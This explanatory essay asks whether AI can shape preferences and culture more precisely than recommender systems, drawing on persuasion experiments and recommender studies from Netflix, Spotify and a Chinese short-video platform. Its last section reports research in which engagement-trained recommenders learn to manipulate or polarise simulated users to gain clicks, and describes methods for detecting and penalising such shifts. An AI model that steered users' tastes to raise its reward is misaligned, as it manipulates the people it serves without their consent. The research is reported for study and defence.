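# Can advanced AI shape culture and user preferences more precisely than existing recommender systems?

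## What would it mean to shape preferences or culture precisely?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. Such systems rank videos on YouTube, songs on streaming services, products in online shops and posts in social media feeds. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) calls them the dominant means of curating cultural content, a job that publishers, gallery owners and patrons did for centuries. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that can write, converse and answer questions. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public.

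A recommender chooses from things that other people have made. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues observe in *Machine Culture* that it adds no new variants to a culture, though it does affect which variants survive and spread. An LLM can write something new for a single reader and then reply when the reader objects. Some researchers infer that advanced AI could steer what people like and believe much more precisely than a recommender can. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "precisely" means and on what the AI is supposed to change.

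### Preferences, tastes, attitudes and culture

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, as in "person A prefers X to Y." A preference is therefore what a person would choose or rank higher, which may differ from what they actually choose, because actual choices also depend on the available options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not follow him that far.

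Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that recommender systems infer preferences from past behaviour, which economists call revealed preference, and that companies have largely dropped user ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. A click is weak evidence of what someone wants, since people also click because they are bored or because an item came first. Asking people directly is also unreliable, because they may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of the question.

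Tastes are preferences among things like music, films or food. An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, a policy or another person. Researchers usually measure attitudes on a survey scale, for instance by asking people to rate their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100. Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, so applying their findings to musical taste requires some caution, as does applying findings about musical taste to attitudes.

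Culture is harder to define. Brinkmann and colleagues define it as information that people acquire from others by social transmission and that can affect their behaviour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media. Together, these definitions suggest that culture consists of the beliefs, practices, values and works that spread between people by social transmission, seen as a pattern across a population. That pattern is not visible in any one person, and an average can hide it too. A town where everyone listens to a little of everything can have the same average taste as a town split into two camps that dislike each other's music. Ferraro and colleagues similarly criticise the usual measures of a recommender's success, which score how well it serves each user but miss its effects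 on the population as a whole.

### Serving a preference and changing one

A streaming service that plays more jazz to a listener who likes jazz is serving a preference she already has. If it adds a track of cumbia, a Colombian dance music she has never heard, to her queue, it has exposed her to something new. If she lets that track and twenty more like it play over the following month because they keep coming up, the service has changed what she consumes. It has changed what she wants only if she would now pick cumbia over jazz when both are equally easy to reach, say in a friend's record collection.

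Only that last change is a preference shift. It is also the one that a platform's records show least clearly, because they contain only plays and skips, and the listener's tastes have to be guessed from those. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before preference and gives rise to it, so a month of listening to cumbia may well lead someone to like it, but somebody has to check whether it did.

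Tastes drift even without a recommender, so checking whether a system has shifted them requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose judging a shift against how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender. They also note that standard engagement measures, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, neither reward nor penalize preference change itself. This leaves open whether a system trained on engagement has an incentive to change preferences.

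### Three senses of precision

Writers on this subject use "precision" for at least three properties. Prediction accuracy is how well a system predicts what a person will choose or answer. The gain from tailoring is how much more effect a message or item has when it is fitted to the individual than the best single version for everyone would have. Steering accuracy is how closely the resulting preferences or culture match a target that someone chose beforehand. A system can be precise in one of these senses but not another. For example, a polling firm may forecast a referendum to within a percentage point but have no way to change votes.

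All three also differ from the size of an effect. Suppose a group averages 50 on a 100-point attitude scale and somebody wants to move the average to 55. System A moves it to 60, and System B moves it to 54. System A has the larger effect, 10 points against 4, but System B is more precise because it misses the target by only 1 point, while System A misses by 5 and leaves the group as far from the target as it was at the start.

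Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give part of this a mathematical form. A firm that wants better predictions, they argue, has two routes. It can learn, by fitting its model more closely to people as they are, or it can steer, by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They measure the capacity for steering as

$$P = \sup_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_f(u), z(u)\big)$$

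$z(u)$ is some fact about person $u$, such as hours spent watching a genre of video, and $z_f(u)$ is what that fact would be if the firm deployed algorithm $f$. The formula averages the expected distance $d$ between the two over all $N$ people in the population, then takes the largest value that any algorithm available to the firm could produce. Hardt and colleagues prove that when $P$ is low, a firm that tries to steer people does little better than one that only learns from past data.

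But $P$ is a measure of how far people move from where they began. An algorithm that threw every viewer's habits off in a random direction would score high on it. For steering accuracy the starting point has to give way to a target $t(u)$, which turns the inner average into a measure of error:

$$\mathrm{error}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_f(u), t(u)\big)$$

Hardt and colleagues do not define this quantity, and persuasion experiments seldom report anything like it. Writing it out exposes a weakness in the example of Systems A and B, which used only averages. System B's average of 54 could mean that everyone rose by 4 points, or that four people in ten rose by 10 points and the rest did not change. Someone who wanted broad, mild agreement would count only the first as a success. For culture, the target is a whole distribution, which is harder to hit than its average.

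### How to read an effect size

Most of the useful evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that gets the treatment (a feed, a message, a conversation) or a control group that does not. This makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Without random assignment, it is nearly impossible to isolate the treatment's effect, because people choose what they watch, and platforms choose for them, based on what they already like. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of the outcome among people. If the SD on the attitude scale above is 20 points, System B's 4-point shift is an effect of 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move a person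 from the exact middle of the group, ahead of 50 in every 100 people, to where she was ahead of 58.

Results given as the number of people persuaded sound more vivid but need more careful interpretation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024) found a small advantage for political ads matched to the reader's personality, and translated it into 2,490 extra people persuaded out of every 100,000. That figure comes from a simulation based on people's ratings of how persuasive they found an ad. A high rating doesn't show that the ad changed someone's attitude, and it is even weaker evidence that it changed their vote.

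Relative gains can also mislead, because a large percentage increase in a small effect can still be a small change in opinion. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, describes survey experiments in 2022 in which Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring ads. They first tested video ads for two policies on more than 23,000 people. They then showed over 5,000 others basic information only, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or an ad that a statistical model had picked to suit the viewer. Matching on one trait, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than using the best single ad. If the best single ad moved opinion by 2 points, a gain of that size would mean the matched ad moved it by 3.4. Matching on several traits added nothing further, and the benefit of tailoring varied a lot between the two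 policies.

An LLM-written message can be persuasive without gaining anything from being tailored to its reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write short political messages on the spot using what participants had reported about themselves. Averaged over four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, the best untailored message by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong traits by 3.12. The gap between the tailored and untailored messages could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that tailoring hurts, but it does show a sizeable effect with no measurable benefit from knowing about the individual. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) likewise found shifts of 2.5 to 4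 points, and neither customising the message nor letting people talk with the AI had a clear advantage over a single generic message.

According to *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* in Kellogg Insight, however, the common theme of a review by the researchers Teeny and Matz is that individualised messages do better than generic ones. The disagreement may partly come from what tailored messages are compared with. A tailored message can beat a typical generic message and still lose to the best one, and only the comparison with the best isolates the gain from tailoring. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what LLMs could do.

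### The claim as a chain of steps

The claim that advanced AI can shape preferences and culture more precisely than recommender systems do is really several claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. The system, or whoever runs it, has to:

1. model the person well enough to foresee how he or she will respond;
2. find an intervention (an item, a message, a conversation) that works on that person;
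3. reach the person and hold his or her attention;
4. shift the preference itself, beyond a click or a polite answer;
5. make the shift last;
6. have many such shifts add up to the intended cultural pattern, while people go on talking to, copying and annoying one another.

Finding what works is harder for attitudes than for shopping. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling goods can see whether a customer bought something and keep adjusting, but that reliable information on voters' attitudes is much harder to get.

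Losses multiply along the chain. Suppose a message moves its readers by 10 points, a fifth of the group reads it, and half of the shift fades. The group's average then moves by 1 point. A planner who knew those fractions could still be precise by sending more messages, but one who didn't know them could not aim well. If the share of readers could be anywhere from a tenth to three tenths, and the share of the shift that lasts anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, the same message could move the average by anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 points, a ninefold range.

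### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The economist Nadav Kunievsky writes in *Polarization by Design* (2025) that advances in AI persuasion "sharply reduce the cost and increase the precision of shaping public opinion". In his mathematical model, a ruling elite needs majority support and can pay to change the share of the public that backs a policy, but larger changes cost disproportionately more. Because the elite does not know which policy it will want next, it does best to keep opinion near an even split, where a small change can create a majority for either side. As persuasion gets cheaper, public opinion reaches that near-even split sooner.

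This is a theory of what elites would do with such a tool. The model assumes the whole chain works, because the elite gets exactly the share of support it pays for. That is a strong assumption when the target is an even split, where a small error matters most. An elite that aims for 50 per cent and gets 49 loses the vote. Kulveit and colleagues treat AI's influence on culture as one strand of a broader argument that people could gradually lose control of the institutions they depend on.

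*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that generative AI has influenced elections much less than predicted because audiences are hard to reach, people adjust their views only slightly when they meet new information, and those adjustments rarely last. It cites an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. The evidence is good, but it concerns ads and elections. A person's vote is tied to party and identity in a way that their taste in films usually isn't, and an ad, unlike a chatbot, can't reply to the person it is meant to persuade.

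Felix Simon accepts that conversational AI persuades, but in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* he objects that the experiments paid people to talk to it, and it is unclear whether they would engage in the same way unpaid. Sceptics now have less reason to doubt the strength of AI persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than skilled and highly motivated humans. Such a contest rewards moving people as far as possible, so System A would win it.

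## How do recommender systems choose, and how much do they change what people consume?

Recommender systems are very good at finding things that people will watch or listen to, but they have a smaller effect on how much people consume. At least one platform used its recommender to discourage late-night viewing, and late-night viewing increased.

### From a log of behaviour to a ranked feed

A recommender starts from a log of what each user saw, played, skipped, liked and shared. The log grows quickly. On one of China's largest short-video platforms, a typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*).

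When someone opens the app, the system first cuts billions of videos down to several million candidates, a step engineers call retrieval. X, formerly Twitter, retrieves both posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everywhere else, according to the description it published with its code.

A model then predicts several of the user's responses to each candidate video, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like or share it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the videos by their totals. On the Chinese platform, the weights are based on the company's business goals, and the system sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

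Small changes to the weights can reorder a feed. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, its documentation valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 2 per cent chance of liking post B and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.077, and post B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.28. Post B ranks first, even though the user is five times as likely to like post A.

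The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", and platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. Two platforms with identical predictions but different weights could therefore show the same person quite different feeds. Whoever sets the weights can also change what millions of people see without improving the predictions.

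Larger models now make the predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released new code in January 2026. X said it had removed every hand-designed feature and now relied on a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, though using a transformer doesn't by itself show that the predictions improved.

Finally, the platform logs the user's response and retrains its models on it. The next version of the recommender therefore learns from behaviour that the previous version helped to produce.

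### Two numbers for a viewer and two for a film

Matrix factorisation, an older method, is the simplest example of how a system can predict what someone will like. It starts with a table that has a row for every viewer and a column for every title. Most cells are empty because each viewer has watched only a fraction of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation fills the gaps by giving each viewer and each title a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict how well a title suits a viewer, the system multiplies each number in the viewer's vector by the corresponding number in the title's vector and adds the products.

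Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, and that the first happens to track romance and the second crime. A viewer has the vector (0.9, 0.2), a dating show has (0.8, 0.1) and a murder documentary has (0.1, 0.9). Her predicted scores are

$$\text{dating show: } 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

$$\text{murder documentary: } 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

so the dating show ranks higher. Nobody has to tell the system what romance is. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the products match the cells that do have entries, and titles that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors. The method also saves a great deal of space. A table of two million viewers and 7,000 titles has 14 billion cells, but two numbers for each viewer and each title come to only about four million. Real systems use longer vectors.

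In this basic form, matrix factorisation ignores the order in which people watched things. A viewer who spent years on crime and then turned to dating shows last week still has one vector that blends the two. A sequence model instead recomputes her vector from her viewing history, taking order into account and giving some titles more weight than others. If she has watched only the two titles above, equal weights produce a vector of (0.45, 0.5), which leans slightly towards crime. A weight of 0.9 on the dating show produces (0.73, 0.18). Training determines which parts of a history get the most weight. Because the model can compute a vector from any history, the system doesn't need to store one for each of millions of viewers.

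### What Netflix would lose with a worse recommender

It's hard to separate how much a recommender changes people's choices from how well it predicts what they would have chosen without it. Netflix shows a new crime drama to people who like crime dramas, and many of them would have found it anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using 35 days of viewing records from early 2025 for about two million American users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

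They built a structural model, which is a model of how people choose that researchers can then run under conditions that never occurred. Each day, viewer $i$ watches one title or nothing, whichever appeals most. The appeal of title $j$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} B_j^{\top} + \sum_{r} \beta_{jr}\, \mathbb{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is the product of two vectors, as in matrix factorisation, except that a sequence model computes the viewer's vector $A_{it}$ from everything she has watched so far. The second term, $\beta_{jr}$, is a boost the title gets if it appears in part $r$ of her homepage, which can be the large banner at the top, the 25 most prominent titles or the 100 most prominent. The last term is random.

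Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random so that its system can keep learning. Two viewers with near-identical histories may therefore see different titles, and the researchers estimated the boost by comparing what such viewers went on to watch. The estimate would be wrong if something the researchers hadn't accounted for affected both what people saw and what they watched.

They therefore checked the model against a randomised experiment, which ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. When people watched a title less because it was less visible, the researchers measured how much of the lost viewing moved to each of the other titles and how much left Netflix altogether. The model's predictions of these shifts correlated with the measurements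 at 0.86. That is a good result for a model of this kind, but the changes in the experiment were about the size of those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing the whole recommender would be a far bigger change, which Zielnicki and colleagues only simulated.

| Simulated replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
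| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user plays something for at least a set number of minutes on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when more of the viewing goes to a few hits.

The popularity list is close to the best single set of recommendations for everyone, so the 12 per cent is roughly what Netflix gets from tailoring. Even random recommendations would keep 84 per cent of engagement. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2008 source that credited recommendations with 60 per cent of what people chose on Netflix. That figure measures something different, because a viewer who picks a recommended film might have watched another if Netflix hadn't recommended that one. Engagement also stays high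 with random recommendations because people can use the search box, and because the simulations didn't change the row of titles that a viewer has already started.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much better algorithms have increased engagement. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix used matrix factorisation about ten years before their study. If engagement today is 100, recommending only popular titles would give 88 and matrix factorisation 96. Matrix factorisation therefore accounts for 8 of the 12 points gained from personalisation, and the following decade of work accounts for 4. That last gain is worth a lot of money to Netflix, but it is modest for ten years of progress in machine learning. What people watch changed much more than how often they watch. Going back to matrix factorisation would raise the concentration of viewing by more than a third, so the newer algorithms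 seem to have spread audiences over more titles.

The 4 per cent could be too high or too low. The simulation used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a well-tuned one would probably have come closer to the current system. But the model also assumes that viewers would trust worse recommendations as much as the present ones, so the researchers think their estimates are probably too low. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They had little reason to play down the recommender's value, so the modest effect is somewhat easier to believe.

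None of this measures preferences. A user who plays less under a worse recommender may want the same things as before but have more trouble finding them. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say precisely how much viewers benefit from the recommendations.

### Foresight and influence in a single recommendation

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch the titles that Netflix recommends to them. For each title, they compared the probability that a viewer who received the recommendation would watch it with the probability that an average viewer would watch it without one. They then divided the difference between these probabilities into three parts.

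Selection makes up 51.3 per cent of the gap, because Netflix recommends the title to viewers who were already more likely to watch it. Exposure, the lift a recommendation would give with an average viewer, makes up 6.8 per cent. Targeting, the extra lift a recommendation gives with the viewers Netflix picked compared with average ones, makes up the remaining 41.9 per cent.

As an invented example, suppose that 3 in every 10,000 average viewers would watch a certain film tonight without a recommendation, and that 103 in every 10,000 viewers Netflix picked for the recommendation do watch it. Selection accounts for about 51 of the 100-viewer difference, so 54 of the picked viewers would have watched the film anyway. Recommending it would raise the number of average viewers who watch from 3 to about 10, a gain of 7. Among the picked viewers, it raises the number from 54 to 103, a gain of 49,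 and the additional 42 come from picking well.

The researchers add selection and targeting and conclude that 93 per cent of the gap comes from finding the right viewers. Adding exposure and targeting is a better way to judge influence, because the recommendation causes both, and they make up just under half of the gap. The rest would exist even if Netflix had predicted everyone's tastes and recommended nothing.

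The model behind the targeting share gives a title in a given position the same boost with every viewer. A boost of a fixed size wins more plays from people who were already close to watching. If it triples the odds, someone with a 1 per cent chance of watching goes to about 3 per cent, and someone with a 20 per cent chance goes to about 43 per cent. Targeting in this study therefore means finding people who already lean towards a title, and the targeting share isn't evidence that Netflix can tell which people are easily influenced.

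Targeting helped most with moderately popular titles. The biggest hits appeal to almost everyone, so there is less to gain from choosing their audience, and the researchers suggest that the smallest titles may be too niche to target well. With matrix factorisation, an older algorithm, selection, exposure and targeting would each account for roughly a third of the gap, which suggests that newer algorithms mainly improved targeting.

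### Narrower listeners, more varied audiences

The comparison between matrix factorisation and Netflix's current system came from a simulation, but Spotify tested personalisation on real users. In April and May 2019, Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

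Personalisation raised podcast plays by 28.9 per cent, but from a low base of about 77 plays per 1,000 users over the two weeks, so the gain was about 22 plays per 1,000 users. Nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

What people heard also changed. Among users who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations, while the differences between listeners were about 6 per cent greater. The first figure isn't strictly a causal effect, because personalisation also changed who listened, and the people it drew in may have had narrower interests. When Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect only for people who would have listened either way, variety still fell.

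The same recommender made each person's listening more uniform and listening across the audience more varied. The audience result agrees with the Netflix finding, but it doesn't hold for every recommender. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which variety stayed the same or rose for each person and fell across the whole group. The two studies used different algorithms and measured variety differently. A planner who wanted to make a culture more or less uniform could not rely on personalisation to do either without first testing the particular system.

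Personalised recommendations also affected listening elsewhere in the app. Plays that began outside the home page, for instance through search, rose by 10.5 per cent. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may have affected what users prefer, but there is a simpler explanation. The row of recommendations disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so a listener who liked the first episode may have found the next one through search or in her own library. She would then have kept listening to a podcast she discovered through a recommendation, which doesn't show that her tastes changed.

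### When a recommender learns from its own influence

Spotify chose its lists before the experiment began and did not update them. Most recommenders do update, and *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop this creates, in which people's choices become training data and the trained system influences their next choices, which become training data in turn. To study the loop properly, researchers would need to know what the system recommended in each round, how people reacted and how the platform then retrained the system. Platforms rarely release such data, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their systems.

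The loop also makes ordinary experiments less reliable. A platform usually tests a new algorithm on a small group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, point out that the new algorithm then learns mostly from behaviour that the old one shaped, and that people who make games or videos have no reason yet to adapt to it. Zheng and Zhao describe a new thumbnail design that had no clear effect in tests before launch but a positive one afterwards, perhaps because creators had redrawn their images to suit it. They give no figures, so it's hard to say how large the problem is, but their example suggests that short tests on small groups can miss some of the effects a recommender has once everyone uses it.

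Luo and colleagues studied a campaign whose purpose the loop may have defeated. In the spring of 2022, the Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record clips of under 30 seconds in which they kindly told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip. The campaign ran for about a week, and the researchers compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group.

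Treated users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Measured in standard deviations, the effects were small (about 0.06 for night use and 0.02 for total use), but they outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

The campaign changed at most one in roughly 400 videos a day, and fewer than one in five treated users received a clip, so Luo and colleagues attribute the large, lasting effect to the recommender. They argue that it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it adjusted their feeds once they responded to the campaign's clips. In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds still differed from the control group's. Games, anime and sport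 took a larger share of recommendations, while local news, cars and books took a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans were already getting before the campaign.

The researchers inferred the retraining from these patterns rather than observing it. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not rise, and this counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app. But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent of its former level, against 3.9 per cent for games, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. The clips may instead have kept some people up later for a few nights until it became a habit, and the feed then came to reflect what people watch at 3 a.m. In that case the recommender would have followed the change in behaviour more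 than it caused it.

On either account, the platform missed its stated target of reducing late-night viewing. Such viewing increased, even though the platform controlled the ranking and knew its users' histories in detail. It may not have tried hard, since it earns money from the time people spend watching and each user got at most one boosted reminder.

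## Why might a system trained on engagement learn to change what its users want?

If the Chinese platform's recommender did keep people up later, it did so by accident. Some researchers worry that a recommender could learn to change its users because the changed users click more. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training on engagement strengthens whatever behaviour produces engagement, including making people easier to please.

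### A taste that pays off after eleven rounds

Suppose a system shows a user one of two items in each round. She clicks item A with probability 0.6, however often she sees it. She clicks item B with probability 0.5 at first, but she comes to like it more as she sees it, so each showing adds 0.02 to the probability, up to 0.9.

A short-sighted system maximises the next response. It compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows A every time, which yields 50 × 0.6 = 30 expected clicks over 50 rounds. A long-horizon system maximises the sum of all the responses to come. If it shows B every time, her click probability climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first 21 rounds, averaging 0.7, and stays at 0.9 for the other 29:

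$$21 \times 0.7 + 29 \times 0.9 = 40.8$$

That is 36 per cent more clicks, and by the end the user prefers B to A. In general terms, let $\theta_t$ be her tastes in round $t$, $a_t$ the item she sees and $r$ the expected response. The two systems then solve different problems:

$$\text{short-sighted: } \max_{a_t} r(a_t, \theta_t) \qquad \text{long-horizon: } \max_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, \theta_t), \quad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

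The incentive comes from $f$, which determines how today's item affects the user's tastes tomorrow. In the long-horizon problem, changing her tastes is a way to get more clicks. If her tastes stayed the same whatever she saw, both systems would show A.

The result depends on how many rounds ahead the system plans and how easily her taste changes. Over 10 rounds, A gets 6 expected clicks and B gets 5.9, so a system planning 10 rounds ahead would leave her tastes alone. B catches up at round 11, when each has a total of 6.6 expected clicks. If each showing of B raises its click probability by $g$, the totals tie at round $1 + 0.2/g$. Lowering $g$ from 0.02 to 0.004 moves the tie to round 51, and A leads over 50 rounds by 30 to 29.9.

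A short-sighted system could still end up showing B. Once B has appeared six times, her probability of clicking on it is 0.62, higher than for A. If the system shows B every tenth round to keep learning, and can estimate her current probabilities accurately, it would switch to B permanently after 60 rounds.

### How short-sighted systems can pick up long-term habits

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a recommender scored on its predictions would learn to make its users more predictable. Hardt and colleagues later called this steering. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to steer is present if changing users would raise the score, revealed if the learning algorithm can detect it, and pursued if the system acts on it. Short-sighted training is supposed to keep the incentive hidden, because the system gets no credit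 for how its choices affect later rounds.

To test this, researchers had programs play a game against their own previous moves. Cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs in large populations often cooperated, although each was still learning only from its present reward. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores by the time they were compared, so the tuning kept them.

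Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service whose simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topic topped their feed. Population-based training made the readers' interests shift faster and further, but only in recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, recommenders trained this way caused less shift than the others. A weak recommender is apparently too inaccurate to exploit its readers. Designing a stronger one to pursue only immediate rewards may not stop it from changing readers' interests if the process that selects among versions rewards long-run results. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed has the most active users six months later is running a slow process of this kind.

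### Recommenders that polarise simulated users

Long-horizon recommenders usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to more total reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define such a program as exploiting its influence over people if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't change tastes. Showing item B meets this definition, because the system would always show A if B stayed at 0.5.

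Researchers trained a simple reinforcement learning program on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and all others with probability 0.1. Partisan users grew fonder of their own side whenever they saw an article from the other side. The researchers based this rule loosely on a field study of social media users.

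The program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it collected clicks by showing articles from the user's own side, which the user now liked more than before. It had no way to shift the centrist user, so it showed that user centrist articles.

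Polarising its users gained the program very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this strategy with a crude one that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article, and the crude strategy did about as well. Yet the program settled on polarising its users each time the researchers retrained it. The simulated users changed only because the researchers had written a rule that made them change, so the simulation shows that a program can find and use such a rule, but not that real people follow one.

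### Judging a shift by the tastes people would have had

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to catch such shifts before a company releases a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to forecast how users' tastes would develop under the new system. They compare the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust. These could be no change, or the drift that would occur if the feed were random, which stands in for having no recommender.

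The comparison scores each item a user chooses in two ways:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the chosen item, $u_t$ represents the user's tastes under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the tastes she would have had under a safe shift. If she values a video at 0.8 but would have valued it at 0.3 if her tastes had drifted on their own, the video adds 0.5 to the distance. During training, researchers can reward a recommender for choosing items that also score well under her safe tastes.

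They tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably in two regions of taste than elsewhere, so that moving people there paid off.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, by original tastes | Same items, by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on safe tastes too | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

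The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but with items that users would not have liked under their original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Training on the safe tastes fixed most of the problem but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and that not every real setting will be like this.

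The long-horizon system gathered its simulated users around the single spot where they were easiest to predict. This looks like accurate steering, but no one had picked that spot as a target. To aim at a chosen target, an operator would have to change the reward. In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) tried this by training one program to polarise simulated users and another to depolarise them. He does not claim that anyone is doing this to real people, or even that current systems could.

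### Asking people what they want to want

A random feed is an odd baseline for how a person's preferences would develop naturally. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes in them. A user may be delighted that she came to like item B if it is a series of language lessons, but wish she hadn't if it is gambling videos. The clicks and the causal chain could be identical in both cases, so studying what caused the shift cannot show whether she welcomes it.

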